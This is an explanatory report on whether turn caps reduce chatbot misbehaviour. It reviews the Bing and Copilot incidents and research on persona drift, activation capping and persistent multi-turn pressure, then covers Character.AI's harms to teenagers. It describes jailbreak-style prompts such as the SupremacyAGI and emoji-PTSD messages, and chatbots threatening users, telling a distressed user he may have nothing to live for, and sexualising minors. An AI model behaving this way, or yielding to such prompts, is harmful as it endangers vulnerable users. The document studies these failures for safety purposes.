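Microsoft also ran classifiers, separate models that sort text into categories, on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. When a classifier flagged something, the software could withhold the reply or steer the user to another topic. The chatbot could also end a conversation itself, and Neowin listed improvements to this "disengagement rate" among the work planned for June. A user with a 30-turn limit might therefore have got only three turns on an awkward subject. Although the cap rose sixfold in under four months, the conversations most likely to go wrong did not necessarily lengthen by as much.

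### Why the increases do not isolate length

As the worked example above shows, the other changes could easily hide an effect of length. If the failure rate rises in proportion to the turn number, a user who fills every session has about 5.2 times as many expected failures with a cap of 30 as with a cap of five, over the same total number of turns. If tagging, filters and a better system prompt meanwhile cut the failure rate at every turn by 80%, the total would end up almost where it started. The total would also stay the same if length had no effect and the other changes achieved nothing, so the total alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

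Going by Microsoft's February figures, most conversations were also too short for the later increases to affect them. Even a severe problem at turn 20 could therefore have been rare overall, though not among conversations that long.

Microsoft could have tested the cap cleanly by randomly assigning users to a short or a long one, keeping the weights, system prompt, filters and tone settings the same, and comparing failures at each turn number. Its weekend test of the 20-turn cap offered a chance to make this comparison, if some users kept the old limit. The accidental drop from eight turns to six on 6 March offered another, although the mistake may have undone other changes too. From these two episodes, the public received only an executive's assurance that things looked fine.

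Hostile replies do not appear to have returned on anything like February's scale while Microsoft was raising the cap. Reports on the later increases recalled the original trouble but mentioned no new wave of it. These were short news items about the new limits, though, and the novelty of provoking Bing had presumably faded. Filters may also have blocked replies that users would once have screenshotted. Still, from mid-March users could again have conversations as long as those Microsoft had warned about, and in February they had needed only days to find the chatbot's worst behaviour. The product had probably improved enough that a long conversation alone no longer often led to hostility, but this doesn't show how much length had contributed before the improvements.

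### The Copilot incidents of February 2024

A year after Sydney, Copilot again produced threats and declarations of superiority, this time in very short conversations. Several involved a message that people copied from one another on Reddit and X. In it, the user asked to keep calling the chatbot Copilot and complained about its made-up "new name, SupremacyAGI" and a made-up legal duty to worship it.

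One user who copied the message needed a few attempts to make it work, according to Windows Central's *Meet Microsoft Copilot's "evil twin," SupremacyAGI*. Copilot then replied by adopting the name and calling itself his "superior" and "master". In his next message he objected and asked what would happen if he refused, and Copilot threatened to hunt him down with drones and robots. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, cautioned that nobody knew whether an earlier exchange had primed Copilot to give one of the published replies, though it thought the message alone might have been enough.

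Users provoked this behaviour with a message that supplied the character and most of the plot. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate 'god-like' persona* reported that Microsoft called the behaviour "an exploit, not a feature".

The second prompt to spread was less obviously an invitation to misbehave. The user claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot not to use emojis because they caused extreme pain. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes an exchange in which Copilot used one anyway, apologised, used emojis three more times and wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died.

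Jacob Roach, a reporter, doubted that such screenshots were real until he got similar replies himself. He tried versions of the prompt 20 or more times in Creative mode, an informal setting that used many emojis, and described the results in Digital Trends' *'Take this as a threat'*. Whenever Copilot ended its first paragraph with an emoji, the rest of the reply deteriorated, in one case into a string of sentences about being the user's enemy and tormentor. When it answered without an emoji, it ended the conversation and asked for a new topic. Asking it to avoid commas, or to use only exclamation marks, caused no such trouble.

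Roach's observation matters for the argument about length because the deterioration happened within a single reply. Once the text contained a promise to avoid emojis followed by an emoji, a mocking or malicious continuation may have become more likely, and each hostile sentence made another more likely. Bing's 2023 quarrel about what year it was had built up similarly over many turns. A turn cap can interrupt that process between replies, but it can't clear the context halfway through one.

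The most serious published reply concerned suicide. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot first told him that he had a lot to live for, but then wrote "Maybe you don't have anything to live for" and ended the passage with a devil emoji. A reporter reviewed the whole conversation for Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm*. Fraser had begun by saying that emojis gave him panic attacks, and all six of Copilot's replies contained them.

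Microsoft and Fraser disagreed about how far he had provoked Copilot. The company said that users had "intentionally crafted" a small number of prompts to get around its safety systems, and that people using the service as intended would not see such replies. Fraser told Davalos and Bass that he had done nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky". Gizmodo reported that Fraser had seemingly tried to confuse the chatbot at one point by asking more than two dozen questions in a single message, and had falsely implied that it had already called itself the Joker. But the reporter thought Copilot had been "unhinged from the start".

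Microsoft's description fits the SupremacyAGI message much better than it fits Fraser's question, which someone in real distress could type without meaning to test a chatbot. A request to leave out emojis also hardly seems like an attempt to get around a safety system, even if many of the people who copied it by late February were hoping for a bad reply, as Roach admitted he was.

The original five-turn cap would not have prevented the SupremacyAGI replies or the ones Roach obtained, and it would have removed only the last of Copilot's six replies to Fraser. Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters and helped its system "detect and block these types of prompts". Its statement didn't propose a new limit on length. Five weeks later the company lifted the caps for paying business customers.

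### Which explanation fits

The events of 2023 are easiest to explain if the cap gave Microsoft time to make other fixes. Microsoft applied it within days, worked on the tone, the tagging and the filters while it was in force, and raised it as these changes arrived. Company executives' comments about improving quality support this, though they were promoting the product. The sequence doesn't show that long conversations were the main cause of the misbehaviour, since a cap also reduces how much people use a chatbot.

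A change of model cannot be the whole explanation. By the time of Fraser's conversation Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, according to Gizmodo, so it probably did not use the weights that had produced Sydney's threats. Roach still judged that "the underlying chatbot hasn't changed", because the replies resembled the old ones so closely. If he was right about the resemblance, the cause may lie partly in something Microsoft carried over from one model to the next, such as its system prompt or its own additional training. Roach also thought this personality was peculiar to Microsoft's product. If so, that also suggests Microsoft's own work was partly responsible, since OpenAI supplied the technology behind both Copilot and ChatGPT. But he did not run a controlled comparison of the two.

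The best reading is that, as in the first explanation, the cap gave Microsoft time for changes that made hostile replies much rarer, but certain prompts could still produce them. Roach found it much harder to elicit them in 2024 than a year earlier. It is uncertain whether an old tendency had survived or a new model had acquired a similar one, but in either case a short conversation was enough to expose it. Length may have made matters worse in some of the original conversations, but Microsoft's later success in raising the cap safely, or fairly safely, is not evidence for or against that.

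The end of the session cap in late 2024 is no easier to interpret. Users in *Am I using it wrong* (2024), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, complained that the relaunched Copilot answered in two or three sentences where it had once written paragraphs. One said that the old version had brought up characters from their story in a new chat a week later, but the new one did not. If that was accurate, clearing a conversation in the capped version had not always removed everything from the context. The capped and uncapped versions would then differ in reply length and memory as well as in number of turns.

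Microsoft could have settled much of this with a testing system it described in April 2023. One chatbot played a user and talked with Bing, based on templates that experts had written. GPT-4 then labelled the harmful content in the transcripts, following guidelines that the team had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. Microsoft said it updated these measurements each time the product changed. It could have used the same system to measure the failure rate at each turn, before and after every increase in the cap, by running conversations of different lengths.

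Microsoft has not published those rates, the results of its weekend test, or a dated list of its changes to the system prompt and the weights. It also hasn't said how often filters withheld a reply or the chatbot ended a conversation. Without that information, it is impossible to tell whether the model improved or the safeguards hid its faults better. In February 2024, the month of the Copilot incidents, Microsoft (2024) still listed turn limits as its remedy for "conversational drift", in nearly the same words as in April 2023. The later transparency note from Microsoft (2026) lists no turn cap among Copilot's safeguards. It describes the company's safety tests at length but, again, gives no results.

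## Experiments on long conversations and on clearing the context

Microsoft blamed sessions of 15 or more questions for Bing Chat's behaviour, and OpenAI later warned that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Researchers have since tested whether long conversations have this effect on other models by measuring their replies as controlled conversations grew longer. Some models became more dangerous as the conversation went on, while others became safer.

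### Measuring drift inside a model

Developers train their models to answer as a particular character, a helpful AI assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each text it reads or writes. They needed direct access to these numbers, so they used three models that anyone can download: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

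They told each model to play 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and pirates, and asked every character the same 240 questions. For each character, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had really taken on the role. They also averaged the activations from answers the model gave as itself. The difference between the two is a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis:

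axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the characters

A reply's position along this axis measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its usual state as the assistant.

To check that the axis influences behaviour, the researchers altered the models' activations. They told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It normally named Alibaba, the company that built it, but when they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Pushing the models' activations towards the assistant end made them comply less often with harmful requests that came with role-play instructions.

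Lu and colleagues then applied the measure to conversations in four areas, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each. Another model (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2) played a user with an invented background, and the model under study answered without a system prompt. In coding and writing, the models drifted only slightly and stayed within their usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, all three models studied moved far towards the other end of the axis, whichever model played the user.

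The maximum length was the same in all four areas, so length alone can't explain the difference. The messages that moved the models furthest included emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and demands that the model examine itself or describe its experience. This gives some support to Microsoft's ban on conversations about the chatbot itself.

The researchers also found that the content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the message it has just received. That may be too strong, because a message about matrix algebra is also a sign that the whole conversation is technical. Part of the 53% to 77% could therefore reflect differences between conversations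 rather than between turns.

If the conclusion is right, a turn cap helps only to the extent that people need a long conversation before they send such messages. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a user's message depends on what came before it. Few people start a conversation by demanding to know what a chatbot feels, but someone in distress may well start with an emotional disclosure.

In a further experiment on two-turn conversations, the researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question in the first message, then made a harmful request in the second. The model complied more often when its first reply lay further from the assistant end of the axis, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. It gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although the two roles lay about equally far from the assistant.

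Further conversation can also return a model to its usual assistant behaviour. In one example, the opening message cast Qwen as a broker of illegal financial information, and it answered several unethical questions in that role. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought its activations back to the range typical of the assistant. When the user made another harmful request, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. A low cap on conversation length would have ended this conversation before the model recovered.

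### Holding the activations in place

Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping, which despite its name puts no limit on the number of turns. It prevents the activations from falling below a chosen point on the axis. Let *h* be the activations at one layer (one of the model's successive stages of calculation), *v* the axis, scaled to length one, and τ the minimum. The software replaces *h* with

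h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of *h* along the axis. If the minimum is 5, activations at position 7 stay as they are, because min(2, 0) = 0. Activations at position 2 receive three units of *v* and end up at 5.

The researchers set the minimum near the average position of ordinary assistant replies and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to role-playing attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This remedy changes how the model computes a reply from its weights and context, but leaves both unchanged.

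They then replayed some long conversations with capping, using the same user messages. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen originally replied, "You're touching the edges of something real", but with capping it gave measured answers and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, Llama originally endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it recognised the message as a sign of serious distress.

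These replays show that a long conversation doesn't have to end badly, even on the subjects that caused the most drift. However, they are selected examples, and the researchers don't claim that the new replies were the best way to treat someone at risk. They also didn't test any of the largest commercial models, whose activations outsiders usually can't read.

### Characters that fade into the default

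In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied models that start a conversation as a character other than the assistant. They assigned eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to seven models: two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each dialogue lasted more than 100 turns. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. In others, the user asked for recipes, travel plans and similar help, using messages from a collection of real conversations.

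To measure the effect of length, the researchers cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and added the same test questions at every cut. A model answered each question with nothing before it, after about 11 turns, and so on up to the full dialogue. The user's messages came from a fixed list and did not respond to the model's replies, so the user was not pressing the model to give in. This makes the experiment a better test of length than one in which the user pushes harder as the conversation goes on.

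As the conversations went on, the models lost their characters' manner of speaking, made more mistakes about the characters' backgrounds and more often referred to themselves as AI. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model without a character. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a model with a character from the same model without one had dropped by about 41%. The models drifted from their characters more when the user asked for practical help than when the user talked about the character, and larger models drifted less.

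Simon Willison had suggested that Bing's rules might have dropped out of the context in long sessions. In this experiment, the characters faded even though their descriptions were still in the context. The longest dialogues were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and every model could read at least 131,000. Keeping instructions in the context is therefore not enough to preserve their full effect.

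As the models fell out of character, they refused more harmful requests. At the start, models playing a character complied with such requests more often than the same models without a character, but this gap narrowed over the dialogue. In the interview dialogues, the models also refused more harmless requests. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped with a question about staging a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 turns.

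These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues because the models started with different characters. Drift lowers risk if it moves a model from a dangerous character to a safer default, and raises risk if it moves the model away from that default or weakens a careful character that the maker assigned.

| Starting point | Direction of drift | Likely effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant, in an emotional conversation | Away from the assistant | Higher |
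| Villain or other permissive character | Towards the default | Lower |
| Character more careful than the default | Towards the default | Higher |

The last row is an inference, because none of the eight fictional characters was a careful professional. It would apply to a chatbot with special instructions for talking to vulnerable people.

A turn cap has the opposite effect in the middle row, because each reset restores the assigned character to full strength. If a villainous character is most willing to help with something dangerous at the start of a conversation, frequent resets keep the user talking to it when it is most dangerous. The finding may not apply to all companion chatbots (those designed or used to simulate a continuing relationship). Their makers may have trained them to stay in character, and their users may spend their turns on emotional conversation rather than recipes.

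The dialogues were also much longer than most real ones. Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that a 100-turn dialogue is longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. A judge model rated how well every reply fitted the character, but the researchers asked the safety questions only at the cuts. The first cut after the start came at about turn 11, so one can't tell from the results whether refusals had already increased within Microsoft's original five-turn cap.

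### A user who keeps asking

The clearest evidence of declining safety comes from conversations in which the user keeps asking for something harmful. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

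For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message and followed every branch, which gave 2,048 complete paths. They repeated this ten times. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 conversations without branching for each model and request. They measured depth by counting individual messages, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the fifty-first.

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
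|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In every row, between 67% and 75% of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply. Safety began to fall around the second reply and then declined more slowly for the rest of the conversation. A limit of 15 turns would therefore take effect after most of the decline.

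Salmani and Lewis warn that they did not isolate the number of turns, because the user's pressure and the model's own concessions also accumulated as the conversations grew. They describe the result as a decline under sustained persistence, not as an effect of turn count alone. It would have helped to include a control group in which the user talked about something harmless for 50 turns and then made the request once.

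Luz de Araujo and colleagues came close to such a control by asking their test questions after a long, unrelated dialogue. Models playing characters refused harmful requests more often as the dialogue grew. The two experiments used different models and requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that persistence matters more than the number of turns.

After about the fifteenth to twentieth turn, the classifier rated roughly half or more of the simulated user's messages as safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the replies continued to get worse. If each reply depended only on the message before it, the replies should have become safer. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions, which remain in the context, made further compliance more likely. They also caution that a classifier can rate a message as safe even when the message pursues the same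 goal indirectly.

Two harmful requests are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and a different classifier might give different percentages. The models were also small, and the simulated user was unusually single-minded. The figures are best read as evidence of what can happen when someone keeps pressing a model for the same thing.

### How earlier text gains influence

The finding that drift can begin early goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li and colleagues, 2024). According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. That is about half the length Microsoft had flagged as risky, though LLaMA-2-70B is a different and now old model.

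Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as the cause. Attention is the part of the model's calculation that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so its share of attention tends to shrink. Leins and colleagues describe a remedy from Li's team that reserves a minimum share for the system prompt, however long the conversation becomes.

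Attention decay fits the fading characters well, since a model that gives less weight to its instructions should act more like its default. It can't fully explain the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, because their models had no system prompt and their assistant character came from training alone. Something in the conversation must have pulled the models away from that character.

The model's own earlier replies can provide some of that pull. Ko and Geiping paired models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and tracked how the wording of their replies changed. When two copies of the same model talked to each other, the debates started alike but gradually moved to an end state characteristic of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. The result held when they removed the instructions to argue for or against, and when they repeated selected debates.

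When different models talked to each other, each tended to move towards its partner's end state, some more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew other models towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplified its partner's tendencies and passed them back.

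Bing's argument about the year may have developed in a similar way. The comparison is limited because the debates had no human user, and Ko and Geiping measured style and opinion rather than harm. A conversation that reaches a model's characteristic end state may be safe or just dull. A turn cap would end the conversation before it got there, but whether that helps depends on the model.

### Summaries, reminders and fresh starts

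If the accumulated text causes the misbehaviour, removing it should help. Microsoft's cap deleted the whole conversation. Many newer tools instead use compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary that the model still reads, so the user can continue the same task.

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction removes drift. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly programming work, from users of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points in a session, they copied the context, added an unrelated question to the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and recorded the reply. They then discarded the copy, so the test did not affect the original session.

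When asked about its preferences, a model in a fresh conversation tends to say it has none. After hours of programming, it might say "Python" and enthusiastically defend the choice. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The researchers compared the score after the real session with the score after meaningless filler text of similar length and structure. They call the difference the drift gap, and it excludes any effect the filler also had.

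In one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models had a drift gap of at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to zero. There was almost no gap on simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, so the drift was mostly in how the models talked about themselves. Several models also wrote far longer replies than a strict format allowed.

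The timing is more relevant to a turn cap. The researchers measured four Claude models at short intervals from the start of the session.

| Model | Drift gap at step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 |

A step is a single message from the user or the model, and an agent using tools writes many steps between user messages. This session averaged about eight steps per user turn, and three of the four models had drifted by step 25, or roughly three turns in. Across all 57 sessions, with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, drift was present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards rather than building up over thousands of steps.

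Compaction made almost no difference to the drift gap, which changed by an average of −0.03 points over 169 compactions. That is within the 0.08-point margin the researchers had chosen in advance as negligible. They may still have missed a brief effect. In the session they studied most closely, they measured drift 100 steps after each compaction. Some models had needed only a few steps to drift in the first place, so even if a compaction removed the drift completely, the drift could have returned before the measurement.

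Full clearing is simpler to assess, because without stored memories the model starts again from a first turn. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 points higher with no earlier context than after the real sessions, but only 0.20 points higher after filler text than after the real sessions. If the two comparisons used the same sessions and questions, the model scored 0.48 points lower after filler text than with an empty context, which is most of the 0.68-point difference. A long context may therefore have an effect of its own, whatever the text contains.

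The researchers also tried to restore the assistant's manner without clearing the context. They inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens in which the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then shows it the expected format for a brief command. Scores rose almost to the maximum on nearly all models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect had not faded after 20 more turns.

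Any structured interruption produced part of this improvement. On Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 without an insertion, 2.91 with the reminder, and between 1.90 and 2.16 with similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions. For following strict output formats, the unrelated exchange worked about as well as the reminder.

The rest of the improvement is less impressive than the scores suggest, because the model is reminded that it has no preferences and then scored on whether it disclaims them. The experiment shows that a model can still follow a recent instruction after a very long session, but not that the same reminder would stop it from encouraging a delusion or giving in to a persistent user.

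Leins and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tried to keep simulated students with ADHD in character. Their conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. Repeating the full character description reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method, which reduced drift by 87%, used a second model to identify which traits had faded and write a specific correction. Correcting the student only when drift became noticeable worked no better than correcting it on a fixed schedule.

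The absolute size of the drift that Ding and colleagues measured is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across the 57 sessions was 0.165 points with their main judge but only 0.037 with five judges combined, and the judges disagreed on whether the gap was positive or negative. Differences between models were more consistent. In tests from September 2026, with the main judge, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 Astra almost none. The researchers also tested Lu's axis on Qwen 3 32B. Pushing the activations back towards the assistant end did not restore the model's manner, and its scores fell slightly. They used a different method from activation capping, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a position on the axis as a measure of behaviour.

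### Failures that a turn cap could prevent

Failures under persistent pressure build up over a conversation, so a turn cap should reduce them. Salmani and Lewis's results for GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request allow a rough estimate of the effect of different caps. Suppose the share of unsafe replies rises in a straight line from 10% at turn one to 54% at turn six, then more slowly to 72% at turn 51. Suppose also that a user spends 50 turns on the request and starts over after each reset.

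| Cap | Expected unsafe replies in 50 turns | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – |
| 30 turns | 26 | 12% |
| 15 turns | 22 | 25% |
| 5 turns | 14 | 53% |

On these assumptions, Microsoft's original cap would roughly halve the unsafe replies, while the cap as raised to 30 turns in June 2023 would achieve little. Even the lower cap gives weak protection if one unsafe reply is enough to do harm. With a 10% failure rate on the first turn, a user who opens ten new conversations has about a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

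It is harder to judge whether a cap would help in emotional conversations. Lu and colleagues found that 15 turns were enough for substantial drift, so a 15-turn cap would come too late. A lower cap would interrupt some conversations before the model encouraged a user's isolation or delusions. It would also clear the context, so the model would start each new session in its ordinary assistant persona. But the same subjects could cause drift again, and the cap would also cut off people who were getting useful support.

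The right cap for a chatbot playing an assigned character depends on which way the character drifts. A cap of around ten turns might preserve a careful tutor or counsellor, though none of these experiments measured that directly. The same cap could make a permissive character more dangerous, because each reset would restore it. The change in manner that Ding and colleagues found in coding sessions appeared so early that, for some models, only a cap of one or two turns would prevent it. A cap that short would make the tool useless in order to prevent something as minor as naming a favourite programming language.

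None of the experiments found a threshold near 15 turns. When safety fell with persistent questioning, most of the fall came within the first six replies, so a limit of five turns is easier to defend than one of 15, at least for the small models that Salmani and Lewis tested. The evidence favours measures that respond to the topic over a fixed turn limit in cases where the subject made the difference, as in the conversations about emotions and AI consciousness.

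## Character.AI's limits on minors, 2024 to 2025

In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat with its characters. It had spent the previous year trying milder remedies: filters, a separate model for teenagers, on-screen notices and reports to parents. Outside groups tested the service during that year, so there is some evidence of which problems remained under those remedies.

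### Characters written by users

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022. Anyone can create a character by giving it a name, a personality and, optionally, a voice, and can then publish it for others to talk to. Some characters imitate celebrities or film heroes, and others are original, such as a teacher, a boyfriend or a therapist. When researchers for ParentsTogether Action, an American advocacy group for parents, published a character for *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), it became available immediately, apparently without any safety review.

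Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) explains that the company's own language model generates the characters' replies. Characters therefore differ mainly in the context given to the model, where the creator's description presumably serves as a system prompt. Microsoft wrote Bing Chat's instructions itself, but Character.AI lets users write much of the text its model receives before replying.

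Conversations are often role-play, in which the user and the character build a story together and describe what they do as well as what they say. Users spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform in late 2025, according to TIME. Common Sense Media's *Character.AI*, a risk assessment by an American non-profit that reviews media for families, classes the service as a social AI companion. Such a product exists mainly to meet social needs and tries to sustain a relationship across many conversations.

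Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who advised ParentsTogether Action, thinks teenagers who are lonely or find socialising stressful are the most likely to become dependent on a character. Characters are available at any hour and usually take the user's side. This is her expert judgement and does not measure how many teenagers become dependent.

### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. The suit claims that he had spent months talking with characters from *Game of Thrones*, Legal Newsline reported. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) describes the suit's claim that he had become dependent on the characters.

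*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) objects to the product's design as well as to particular replies. It alleges that developers deliberately give chatbots humanlike qualities to blur the line between fiction and reality. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also objected to "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Better filters would not have addressed this part of her case, because a filter can remove a bad reply without making a character seem less human.

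Two Texas families brought another suit in December 2024. They allege that the platform exposed their children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm, according to The News International. They also allege that a chatbot suggested that killing one teenager's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). More parents sued in September 2025.

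In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including wrongful death. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would support a legal claim if they were true, so Conway did not rule on whether a chatbot caused a death.

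The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported, although she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. The company would have to keep defending its product's design in court.

### Filters, a teen model and parental reports

Character.AI's remedies acted on different parts of the system that produces and displays a reply.

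| Date | Remedy | What it acts on | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stricter moderation for minors, self-harm pop-up | Filters and the screen | Role-play and attachment |
| December 2024 | Separate model for under-18s | Weights, filters or both | Long role-play with user-written characters |
| December 2024 | Minors can't edit a character's replies | Context | Anything minors type as themselves |
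| December 2024 | Notice after an hour, new disclaimers | The screen | The conversation and its history |
| March 2025 | Weekly report to a parent | Supervision outside the chat | The chat itself |
| 29 October 2025 | Two hours of chat a day for minors | Time | The history, so a story can resume the next day |
| By 25 November 2025 | No open-ended chat for minors | Access to the feature | The same chat for adults |

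The October 2024 changes came on the day Garcia sued and aimed to stop minors from having sexual conversations with characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* also lists closer moderation, better detection of talk about self-harm, and a pop-up message about self-harm. Later that autumn the company promised a separate model for minors, a clearer disclaimer that the characters were not real, and a notice after an hour of chat. Futurism noted that the company gave no firm dates.

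The separate model for teenagers arrived on 12 December, three days after the Texas families sued. The company said it had developed the model over the previous month, so the suit can't have prompted the work, though it may have sped up the announcement. The model was meant to be more conservative in its replies, especially about romance, according to The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.

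It is unclear how far the teen model's weights differed from the adult model's. The Verge's headline described retraining, and the company spoke of a new model. But the company's community guidelines, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, describe an under-18 model with "additional and more conservative classifiers". New weights would make the model less likely to write romantic replies, while a classifier can only catch such replies after the model has written them.

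The guidelines also limited minors to a narrower set of characters. This restricted the model's context by removing some of the character descriptions that would otherwise steer it. The ban on editing replies also restricted the context. Users had been able to rewrite a character's latest reply, and the model would then treat the altered text as its own. A teenager could use this to lead the model towards content it would not otherwise have produced.

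The hourly notice and the disclaimers gave users information but did not end the session or clear its history. Adults received the notice too, and TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* notes that characters posing as therapists also carried disclaimers.

In March 2025, Character.AI added a weekly email telling parents how long their teenager had spent on the platform and with which characters. The teenager had to add the parent's email address, and ParentsTogether Action found that account setup did not include this option. The email might show that a teenager had spent three hours with a character called Art Teacher, but it did not include what the character had written.

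By the summer, Character.AI's new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, thought some of the filtering went too far. He told CNN (2025) that the model might censor a mention of blood in vampire role-play, and that he wanted it to consider context more. The complaint was reasonable for a storytelling product. It also shows that he was still working on better filters less than four months before the ban.

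### Tests of the version for teenagers

The child-safety groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative carried out the most detailed test before the ban. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account registered to a minor for each. For each child, they chose ten characters that had at least 5,000 earlier interactions and were likely to appeal to someone with that child's interests.

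The researchers talked to each character for 15 minutes and stated the child's age within the first five. They kept the 26 characters that offered ideas and asked questions, then held further conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with each. They counted 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours of chat, or one every four and a half minutes. Each reply counted once, however many harmful sentences it contained.

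| Category | Harmful replies | Examples of what counted |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Sexual role-play, flirting, excessive praise |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to be human, asking for more time together |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | Suggesting robbery, offering drugs |
| Mental health risks | 58 | Advice to stop taking medication, insults |
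| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Slurs, failing to challenge a stereotype |

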